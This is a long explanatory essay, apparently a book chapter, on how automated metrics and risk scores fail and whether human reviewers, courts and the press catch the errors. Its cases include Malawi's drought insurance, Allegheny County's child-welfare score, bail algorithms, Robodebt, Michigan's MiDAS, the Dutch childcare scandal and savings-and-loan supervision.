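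Insurers call this gap between the index and the loss *basis risk*. It can also arise when the model behind the index is out of date, as in Malawi. The government bought drought cover for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme set up by the African Union. Drought followed, and the government estimated that about 6.5 million people would need food aid. The scheme's model, which combined satellite rainfall data with assumptions about crops, put the number affected at about 21,000, which was too few to trigger a payment.

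Malawi disputed the result, and a review found that the model assumed a slow-growing type of maize. Many farmers had switched to faster-growing types, which needed rain at different times. After the scheme's staff corrected this assumption, the model showed a much worse drought, and the scheme agreed to pay about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the government declared a disaster.

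The original model could not detect that farmers had changed seed, because a satellite rainfall record is the same whichever maize is planted. Correcting it also depended on the insurer's willingness, since Malawi was due nothing under the model both sides had accepted, and an insurer could have refused to reopen the question. A person with discretion over payments can also use it to withhold them, and automatic triggers are meant to remove that risk.

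### Who could see the error

These cases ran at very different speeds, but the fastest loop was also the one whose errors people put right soonest.

| Case | Pace of the automated step | What people could put right | What those affected could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in the United States | Daily | Some of the money, years later | The rent, but not what it would have been without the software |
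| Care hours in Arkansas | At each assessment | Later hours, but not care already missed | The cut, but not the coding error |
| Collateral on Binance | Seconds or minutes | Some of the money, within days | A different price on other exchanges |
| Drought cover in Malawi | Once a growing season | The payment, months late | Far more hungry people than the model had estimated |

Binance's customers and Malawi's government could each compare the faulty number with another one. The customers could point to the price of the same token on another exchange, and the government had its own estimate of how many people needed food. Arkansas beneficiaries could show that their hours had changed, but the state could answer that the old hours had been too generous. Tenants had no comparable figure, so to show an overcharge they needed an estimate of what rents would have been if landlords had set them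 independently. The two sides can argue about such an estimate for years.

A second number was not enough by itself. Binance wanted to keep its customers and had the money to repay them, and Malawi's insurer wanted to sell policies to other governments. A disabled person in Arkansas needed free legal help just to get a hearing.

Speed matters more for when a person can usefully intervene. If a rent changes once a day, a manager has time to read it, and a nurse already visiting someone's home has time to question a score. Nobody could have reviewed each forced sale on the night of 10 October. Someone at Binance could have beforehand compared its prices with those on other markets, or written a rule to pause sales of collateral whenever the prices were far apart.

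## Do people notice when a metric has gone wrong?

When officials override a metric, they may correct a mistake or introduce one. Most research on overrides tests whether they make decisions more accurate on average. With proxy drift, the question is instead whether people can tell when a metric that used to work has started to fail. Studies often merge these questions, even though the same reviewer can do poorly on one and well on the other.

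In this invented example, software makes a yes-or-no recommendation in each of 100 cases and gets 85 right. After a fault in its data, it gets only 40 right. The table compares three reviewers.

| Invented figures, per 100 cases | Right decisions while the metric works | Right decisions after it fails | Overrides before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 85 | 40 | 0 and 0 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 71 | 44 | 20 and 20 |
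| Overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones | about 87 | 62 | about 10 and 26 |

The random reviewer does harm while the metric works, because 17 of her 20 overrides reverse a correct recommendation. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them reverse wrong recommendations, which is hard when only 15% of recommendations are wrong. If the reviewer in the last row reversed 10% of the correct recommendations instead of 5%, most of her overrides would be mistakes too, though she would still catch the same six errors. Most overrides can therefore do harm even when a minority of them are based on real information.

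In the table, that reviewer adds fewer than two right decisions per 100 while the metric works, and 22 after it fails. A study done before the failure might conclude that she is hardly worth employing. Her overrides also rise from about 10 to 26, so any manager who counted them would have a warning. The random reviewer's overrides stay at 20, so counting them would not reveal the failure.

### A fault in a child-protection score

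Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that turns a family's official records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

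The county later discovered that database queries sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history, so the screen showed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw on 11,802 calls with the scores they should have seen. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving workers false information about children at risk.

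Workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than displayed and about 30% of the others. The home visits suggest they chose well. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the displayed score had understated the risk, but in only 15% of the others in that range.

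Workers also overrode about a third of the flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that workers could spot both false alarms and missed ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to act on their doubts.

The evidence on false alarms turned out to be thin. In 2022 the same researchers studied the fault again in a paper with almost the same name, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), which covers 10,946 calls after the tool's launch. Only 41 of them were flagged by mistake, so the gap between 66% and 57% amounts to about four calls.

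The later paper also changes the comparison, setting wrongly flagged calls against unflagged calls with similar true scores rather than against flagged calls in general. Workers seemed to investigate the wrongly flagged calls more often than the unflagged ones, and the investigations led to services less often. The two results are compatible, because a mistaken flag may have made workers more likely to investigate, but by less than a genuine flag did.

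The numbers are much larger for missing flags. By the later paper's counts, 2,849 calls should have carried a flag, but 1,958 of them didn't. Workers investigated these calls at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

It is still unclear what the workers were noticing. Fogliato and colleagues found that a family's characteristics partly predicted whether the fault affected its score, so calls with understated scores may simply have sounded worse on the telephone. If so, a worker who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern as one who recognised that it was wrong.

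Workers did pay attention to the tool, however. After it arrived, they investigated 77% of the calls in the highest-risk group, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The score apparently influenced them, but they still used what the caller said and what they could look up in the county's database.

None of this shows that workers realised the tool was broken. The researchers suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that they didn't. The approval rule would have made the fault harder for supervisors to detect as well. Workers had to tell a supervisor when they dismissed a flagged call, but not when they investigated an unflagged one. Nearly all the flag errors were missing flags, so the workers' corrections left no record of disagreement. Workers in Allegheny County were good at correcting individual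 cases, but this did not lead anyone to revise the metric.

Even a record of disagreement would have been hard to interpret. The news agency AP reported that the county's social workers disagreed with the scores about one-third of the time. That might mean that the tool was faulty, or that it was sound and the workers were using good judgement. The county could have told which only if it knew the usual rate of disagreement.

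### How caseworkers explain a score they doubt

The Allegheny data show what workers decided but not what they thought of the score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) had transcripts of workers' discussions. They studied 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers considered 207 reports of maltreatment, spending about 12 minutes on each. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The county told these teams to form a first view of each case before looking at the score.

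When the score matched the team's view, the team moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Caseworkers found middling scores useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score clearly contradicted them, they usually said the software was wrong because it gave too much weight to old history or to a parent's drinking, or because it had no information about the family's present circumstances. Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led the team to look again at a child's unexplained cuts.

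Many of these explanations were reasonable. The software had no information from the current report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured. But if teams can explain every disagreement with the score, they can also explain away a malfunction. One team saw a surprisingly low score of 1 and decided that the family probably had no history. The fault in Allegheny County turned real histories into zeros, which produced low scores, and a team that reasoned this way would have accepted them.

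The caseworkers also knew little about what went into the score. Some expected it to rise if a parent had a criminal record, which the software did not use. They therefore couldn't distinguish a score that was wrong by design from one that was wrong because something had broken. One caseworker proposed a test that might have revealed a fault. She said if a family had already lost a child and the score wasn't high, there was a problem with the tool.

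The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the software, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but they could have missed a modest one in a sample of this size. Still, the transcripts suggest why a faulty metric can stay in use even when people pay attention to it. People look most closely at the scores they disagree with, and they already have reasons to discount those scores.

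### What happens to accuracy when people override

The largest body of evidence on average accuracy is less favourable to human judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges had to release as many defendants as possible before trial while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6.

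A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, whatever her skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% whom the algorithm ranked as safest. Nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they estimated those outcomes from the lenient judges' results. They could do this because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which means that defendants jailed by a strict judge resemble some of those released by a lenient one.

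*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of a study it published, reports that judges overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random.

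The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they used different information from outside the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated events. In the days after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants.

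Information that the software lacks therefore helps a judge only if it bears on the outcome and the judge gives it roughly the right weight. That was difficult in this court because judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant nothing.

The researchers also had to use a metric to measure accuracy. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, two equally law-abiding defendants can face different chances of a new arrest, and a judge who allowed for this would look less accurate. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent crimes, so this problem probably doesn't explain the main finding. But a study of this kind cannot detect drift in its own outcome measure.

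Evidence from private firms supports this. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often went against the test results hired workers who left sooner. These managers may have wanted something other than a long stay, such as skill with customers, but turnover is expensive for firms in this sector.

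Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override software that decided which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by about 6% on average, but they helped with products whose sales were still growing. A new product has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages may know something that isn't in the data yet. The sales history of an established product already reflects most of what she knows, so her override mainly adds noise.

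### Where people and software did better together

Child protection provides the best evidence that discretion can also improve accuracy. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 families in another American county. Teams deciding which families to investigate could check a risk score for some families but not for others, and did so in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

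Among children whose cases came with a score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams did not carry out more investigations overall. They also did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The notes of their discussions suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Even when a score was high, the teams had to decide whether a visit would make the child safer, because the software predicted only whether the child would be removed from home.

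Grimon and Mills calculate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This finding is less certain than the fall in injuries. Legal and practical constraints prevented the researchers from letting the algorithm make every decision for one group of families, so they had to estimate how such a group would have fared.

The child-welfare studies also give some reason to doubt that discretion favours the well-connected. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that in Allegheny County, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to nine. The gap had also been nine points before the tool was introduced.

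*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often professionals use information that an algorithm lacks. It examined a college advising programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided what to do. Advisers could choose among 20 kinds of intervention, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling.

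The statistical test pairs students who look alike in the administrative data, then repeatedly swaps the advisers' actions within pairs at random. If the real actions fit the students' later results better than the shuffled ones, the advisers' choices reflected information that was not in the data. Five kinds of intervention passed the test, and they made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, hence the estimate that two-thirds were potentially "expertly targeted".

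The word "potentially" matters because a kind of intervention can pass the test if it changed students' results, even if advisers handed it out without much thought. Three of the five were associated with worse grades, which could mean that advisers gave the most help to students in trouble or that the help did no good. The test also used only what the university knew about students when they enrolled, so an adviser who reacted to last term's grades would seem to have special knowledge, even though software could easily have used the same grades. Some of the expertise is probably real, because the advisers' written comments mention family troubles and money problems that no database held.

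These results differ partly because the tasks were different. The judges were predicting the same event as the algorithm, mostly from the same information, while the child-welfare teams and advisers had new information and were considering a broader question. People seem to help most when the metric covers only part of the decision.

### How a reviewer stops checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false alarm despite evidence against it. Allegheny's workers avoided most errors of omission and may have made some errors of commission.

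Other professionals have done much worse. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The scan gave them the outside information that a reviewer needs, but the suggestion changed how they read it. No patient's health depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than usual.

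Fogliato and colleagues review earlier research which found that people rely too much on automated advice when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they expect to answer for the result. They add that their own findings may reflect experience, since many of Allegheny's call workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. Workers trained with a score from their first day might never acquire that skill. If so, their check on the score could weaken over several years as experienced staff leave, even if the rules stay the same.

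A person may also follow the metric because it is safer for her career. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, but they could now point to the recommendation if someone they released then committed a crime.

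Fear of blame can also make decisions harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election, and so more public scrutiny, became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make their decisions noticeably better.

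In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, then blame that person for missing them. Green would instead require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice.

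Green's first argument goes too far if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm. Allegheny's workers compensated for almost 2,000 missing flags, and the child-protection trial found benefits that show up in hospital records. But those cases also support Green's remedy, because only measurement could have shown that these workers would do well and that most of the bail judges would do badly. His second argument applies to organisations that cite a power to override the algorithm without showing that anyone uses it.

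### Amazon's supervisors and naviHealth's targets

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described the company's productivity system in a letter connected with a labour dispute at a Baltimore warehouse. The system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", though the lawyer wrote that supervisors could override it. Colin Lecher published the details in The Verge in 2019. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the site for low productivity in a little over a year, and about 2,500 people worked there at the time of his report.

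Amazon then denied that an automatic system dismissed its employees, and said that it gave people coaching and support first. The two accounts could both be true, because if the system acted unless overridden, Amazon could still say truthfully that a person was involved. To judge whether that involvement protected workers, we would need to know how often supervisors stopped a termination and what happened to those who did so regularly. If supervisors never used their power to override the system, it protected workers no better than the approval of the Michigan staff who let thousands of wage-averaging findings through.

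naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how long an older patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news site, that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a group of patients with an average prediction of 17 days, a 1% margin allows an average difference of about four hours. Employees who strayed too far from the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

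Such a target also removes the evidence that the prediction is wrong. If staff arrange for payment to end on the predicted day, many patients will leave on or near that day, and the prediction will look accurate in the records. The same problem affected the bank that charged high interest and then saw the defaults it had predicted. A case manager who thought a patient needed another week could have provided evidence against the prediction, but her employer counted that as poor performance.

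UnitedHealth has said that the software is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions, which doctors make under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients' families sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. Even if both figures are right, the 90% figure is not the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

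In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These depend partly on policy documents in which UnitedHealth promised that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. In the 2025 ruling, the judge did not decide whether the predictions had replaced medical judgement.

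### When review works

Review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the metric leaves out. Allegheny's workers heard the call and could open the original records, so a wrong zero in the software did not mislead them about the family. A reviewer who sees only the score has to guess whether it is right. Reviewers also need to know roughly what goes into the score, or they will mistake a fault for one of its ordinary limitations, as the Douglas County caseworkers could easily have done.

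Reviewers need time to use that information. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report and sometimes as long as 40. A quota of reviews per hour therefore limits how many of them can involve a telephone call. Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they learn. The Australian officials who spoke to jobseekers at the cancellation stage could reject the provider's report but could not decide that the penalty was too harsh.

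Disagreeing must also be no harder for the reviewer than agreeing. Managers can make it harder without threatening anyone, for example by requiring a written explanation or a supervisor's signature only when she departs from the recommendation. They can also make agreeing harder by requiring her to override a certain share of cases to prove that she is paying attention, in which case she will start to resemble the random reviewer in the table.

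Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet, because people often see only some of the results of their decisions. A judge learns when a defendant she released is arrested again, but never learns that one she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. A call worker who dismisses a report may hear of the family again only if somebody else calls. People learn from such one-sided feedback to avoid the mistakes they can see, which may make them harsher without making them more accurate.

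Even if each individual gets perfect feedback, people may not notice that a metric is failing in general. The 41 mistaken flags in Allegheny County arose over 17 months, or fewer than three a month across the whole hotline. A single worker might have seen one or two and reasonably treated each as an oddity. The missing flags were far more common, but a worker could recognise one only if she knew what the score should have been. Somebody had to gather the cases, recalculate the scores from the original records and compare the new scores with the old ones.

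## Was human judgement the main check, or one of several?

Front-line staff did not stop any of the three failing welfare systems in Michigan and Australia, although some tried. Claimants, lawyers, judges and reporters exposed the first two. Lawyers the department had hired to advise on something else noticed the fault in the third.

| | MiDAS in Michigan | Robodebt | Cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework |
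|---|---|---|---|
| Who first saw the fault | Accused claimants, their lawyers and the judges who heard appeals | Government lawyers and policy staff, before the scheme began | Outside lawyers, in September 2023 |
| Who could stop it | The unemployment agency | Ministers and heads of department | The head of DEWR, the employment department |
| How long it ran | 22 months | More than four and a half years, including pilots | 27 months |
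| Warnings that did not stop it | Judges' rulings and a growing backlog of appeals | Internal advice, staff complaints, tribunal rulings and a law firm's draft advice | Advocates' fears about automation and a query from Services Australia |
| What did | Probably press coverage and lawsuits | Two Federal Court cases | Legal advice |

### How Michigan's system came to a stop

MiDAS began flagging people for fraud in October 2013, and lawyers across the state were soon flooded with calls, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that he saw a big rise in fraud cases around the time the new system started. A bankruptcy lawyer mentioned in *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* used to have at most one client a year with debts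 to the agency, but in 2015 he had as many as 30. Neither man could see the software, but both could compare their cases with those of earlier years.

The state's administrative law judges, who hear benefit appeals, were also among the first to warn of problems. The Detroit Free Press article *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* reports that agency managers complained about them to a senior official in the hearing system, who then pressured the most critical judges. One judge said he had ended up on an agency "hit list" and lost the right to hear fraud cases.

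The state also had appeal figures that should have worried it. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit covered in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and judges sided with the agency in only 21% of the cases that didn't involve fraud. In fraud appeals the share was 8%, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals are a skewed sample, but losing more than nine in ten fraud appeals gave the agency good reason to review how it identified fraud.

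Many of the accused never reached a judge. According to Undark, the first questionnaire went to an online account that people had little reason to open once their benefits ended, and they had ten days to answer. Letters went to old addresses. The agency had laid off hundreds of staff who used to investigate fraud, and in one month of 2014 about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to its phone line went unanswered. The finding became final after 30 days. Kohl notes in *Automated Stategraft* that a judge could no longer hear the merits of the case after that, even if the claimant had never received the decision.

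State officials were still defending MiDAS when Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) appeared on 10 August 2015, but the agency stopped letting the system decide cases alone that month. Kohl quotes the software's vendor, who recalled that officials said "I guess maybe you should turn it off now" only after the newspapers had made it a big enough issue. The vendor had an interest in blaming its customer, and a federal class action had begun the same year, so press coverage may not have been the only reason for the change. Gongwer, a Michigan news service, points out that the public has never had an account of who knew what, and when. Gongwer asked for officials' communications and received fee estimates of many thousands of dollars.

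The state auditor's reports came out in 2016, after the worst was over. That May, according to Michigan Public (2016), Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every automated finding and warned that the state could lose federal money for running the programme. Undark credits his pressure with bringing about the partial audit that found a 93% error rate. Claimants waited nearly nine years for their settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but spared the agency's leaders a trial.

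### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

Robodebt's central fault was known inside the government before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might conflict with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that David Mason, an acting director there, called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the proposal got past this advice because the version that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

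The department had matched tax and benefit records for years. Under the old system, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched her real income, so they mostly applied this crude method to people with steady wages, for whom it works.

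One of these officers, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that staff were being asked "to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she emailed the head of the department to warn that the method had changed dramatically in 18 months. Taylor could see the fault because she knew how the job used to work, but the scheme carried on. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails because staff wrote them after the scheme had collapsed. Still, SBS reports an official finding that employees had felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

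In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, which might have settled the question for everyone. Instead it looked for better evidence in the cases it had lost and went on averaging in the rest, so the tribunal corrected individual cases without ending the use of the metric. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

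The national Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 did more harm than good. He had doubts about the scheme's legality, but the departments gave him a legal opinion in favour of averaging and a misleading explanation of the earlier advice against it. In April he reported that the system raised debts that were accurate based on the information available, and ministers cited his report against critics for years. In August 2018 a private law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version.

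Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The second case, Amato, ended in a settlement, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. That November, the government gave up debts based only on averaging.

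The department launched the full online system in September 2016, and by December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Getting somebody to act took another 35 months. The Australian Government has since acknowledged that other checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did. Those checks had also become easier for ministers to ignore. Crikey describes how the government of the day attacked the tribunal's independence and sidelined the body that oversaw the tribunal.

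### Quality checks that assumed the answer

The Targeted Compliance Framework drew warnings from the start. *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (Michael West Media, 2025) reports that the Australian Council of Social Service had called for its abolition since 2018. Advocates repeated their concerns to the parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 amendments. They were right that automation would hurt vulnerable people, but they were warning about the whole scheme. Nobody seems to have told DEWR that its software ignored the discretion Parliament had just created. Services Australia came closest when it asked, in April 2021, what deleting "must" would do.

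Both agencies had quality checks, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains why they missed the fault. Before each release, DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules. The Ombudsman could find no assurance that these tests also compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a team that investigated serious harm to individual customers, and a system for checking whether legislation supported its decisions. But staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so unlawful cancellations looked normal to them. The French method, in which tax lawyers worked out test answers independently of the programmers, would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

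The unlawful cancellations began in April 2022, and the outside lawyers raised the problem 17 months later, in September 2023. DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, nearly ten months after the first warning. It made no public announcement and did not tell the Ombudsman until late November. If the 964 people affected lost their payments at a steady rate, more than a third lost them after DEWR knew there might be a problem. The Ombudsman accepts that the right course in September 2023 was unclear, but says that DEWR knew enough by March 2024 to act without delay.

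DEWR was also slow to fix faults it found itself. Its IT staff discovered in April 2020 that a programming error was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and released the fix more than two years later.

### Did outsiders need the front line?

The outside checks depended mainly on claimants and did not require caseworkers to pass on what they knew. Carney read the statute, the lawyers read their clients' payslips, and reporters interviewed people who had received absurd bills.

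Removing caseworkers may even have helped outsiders to see the fault. The department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, which left thousands of people angry about the same thing at the same time. The framework's unlawful cancellations came at about one a day, spread across the country, and went unnoticed for much longer than Robodebt's debts. On this evidence, a small automated error may be harder to detect than a huge one.

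Losing the staff did hurt outsiders, though, because claimants can contest a decision more easily if somebody explains it to them. Robodebt's notices didn't show how the department had calculated the debt, and its designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letter to push people online. Michigan's claimants couldn't get through on the phone. Without an explanation, people miss deadlines or pay what they don't owe, and their cases never reach a tribunal or a newspaper. Eventually there will also be no more people like Taylor, because staff who join after the change have no memory of the old method to compare with the new one.

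Human judgement was probably the main check on individual cases in Australia before Robodebt, because compliance officers stopped many bad debts before anyone received a bill. It was plainly not the main way to get a bad metric changed. Staff objected to Robodebt for years without effect, and courts, lawyers and the press applied the decisive pressure.

That conclusion comes from a biased sample. Inquiries investigate disasters, which are the cases that front-line staff failed to prevent. If a caseworker persuaded her manager to drop a bad rule in its first month, no inquiry would have examined how she did it.

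### Dutch officials with a harsh rule

Two other episodes show what happens when people stay in the process but have too little freedom, or a great deal of it.

Dutch parents can claim an allowance for part of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. For years, the tax office demanded back the whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share. A mother who received €10,000 and had to contribute €2,000, but had receipts for only €1,800, would have had to repay all €10,000 because of the missing €200. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Unprecedented Injustice*, when about 26,000 parents were estimated to have been wronged. The government resigned the next month.

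Officials handled these files. From 2013 a risk model selected some applications for checking without giving a reason, but a person then examined them. The officials could see how small the gaps were but still demanded the full amount, because the tax office believed that the law left it no choice. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it reversed itself and held that the office could consider whether demanding the full amount was proportionate.

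Here too, an insider had objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. A lawyer for some of the parents, a few persistent journalists and two members of parliament exposed the scandal.

The officials had discretion over whom to investigate. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. An office can therefore use plenty of human judgement but none at the point where a family needs it.

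### Bank supervisors who waited

American bank supervisors in the 1980s had the opposite problem. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money for home mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old fixed-rate loans. By the end of 1982, about 400 thrifts were insolvent, not counting intangible assets such as goodwill. Their federal supervisor could have closed them, but its insurance fund didn't have enough money to repay all the depositors. The supervisor instead lowered the minimum capital requirement, allowed more generous accounting, and hoped that rates would fall.

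Waiting was risky because an insolvent thrift's owners have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes its insured depositors $100 million and has assets of $95 million. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurance fund loses $5 million. If it stays open, the owners can bet on a property scheme that has an even chance of leaving the thrift with $110 million or $70 million. On average the bet reduces the thrift's assets to $90 million, but the owners gain $10 million if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. The fund's expected loss rises from $5 million to $15 million.

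Powerful people could also ask a supervisor to wait. In April 1987, five senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings. Charles Keating, the thrift's owner, had raised donations for all five. Soon afterwards, the examiners recommended seizing Lincoln. Their superiors in Washington left it open for two more years, and its collapse cost taxpayers more than $2 billion.

More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), estimate the total cost at about $153 billion, most of which fell on taxpayers. Delay in dealing with failing thrifts caused only part of that cost, but Congress could legislate against it. A 1991 law introduced *prompt corrective action*, a set of capital levels at which supervisors must act. As a bank's capital falls, it faces tighter limits on dividends, growth and other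 activities. Once its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it, unless they explain in writing why another course would be better.

The triggers had some effect. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law without taking offsetting credit risks. The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never triggered the process.

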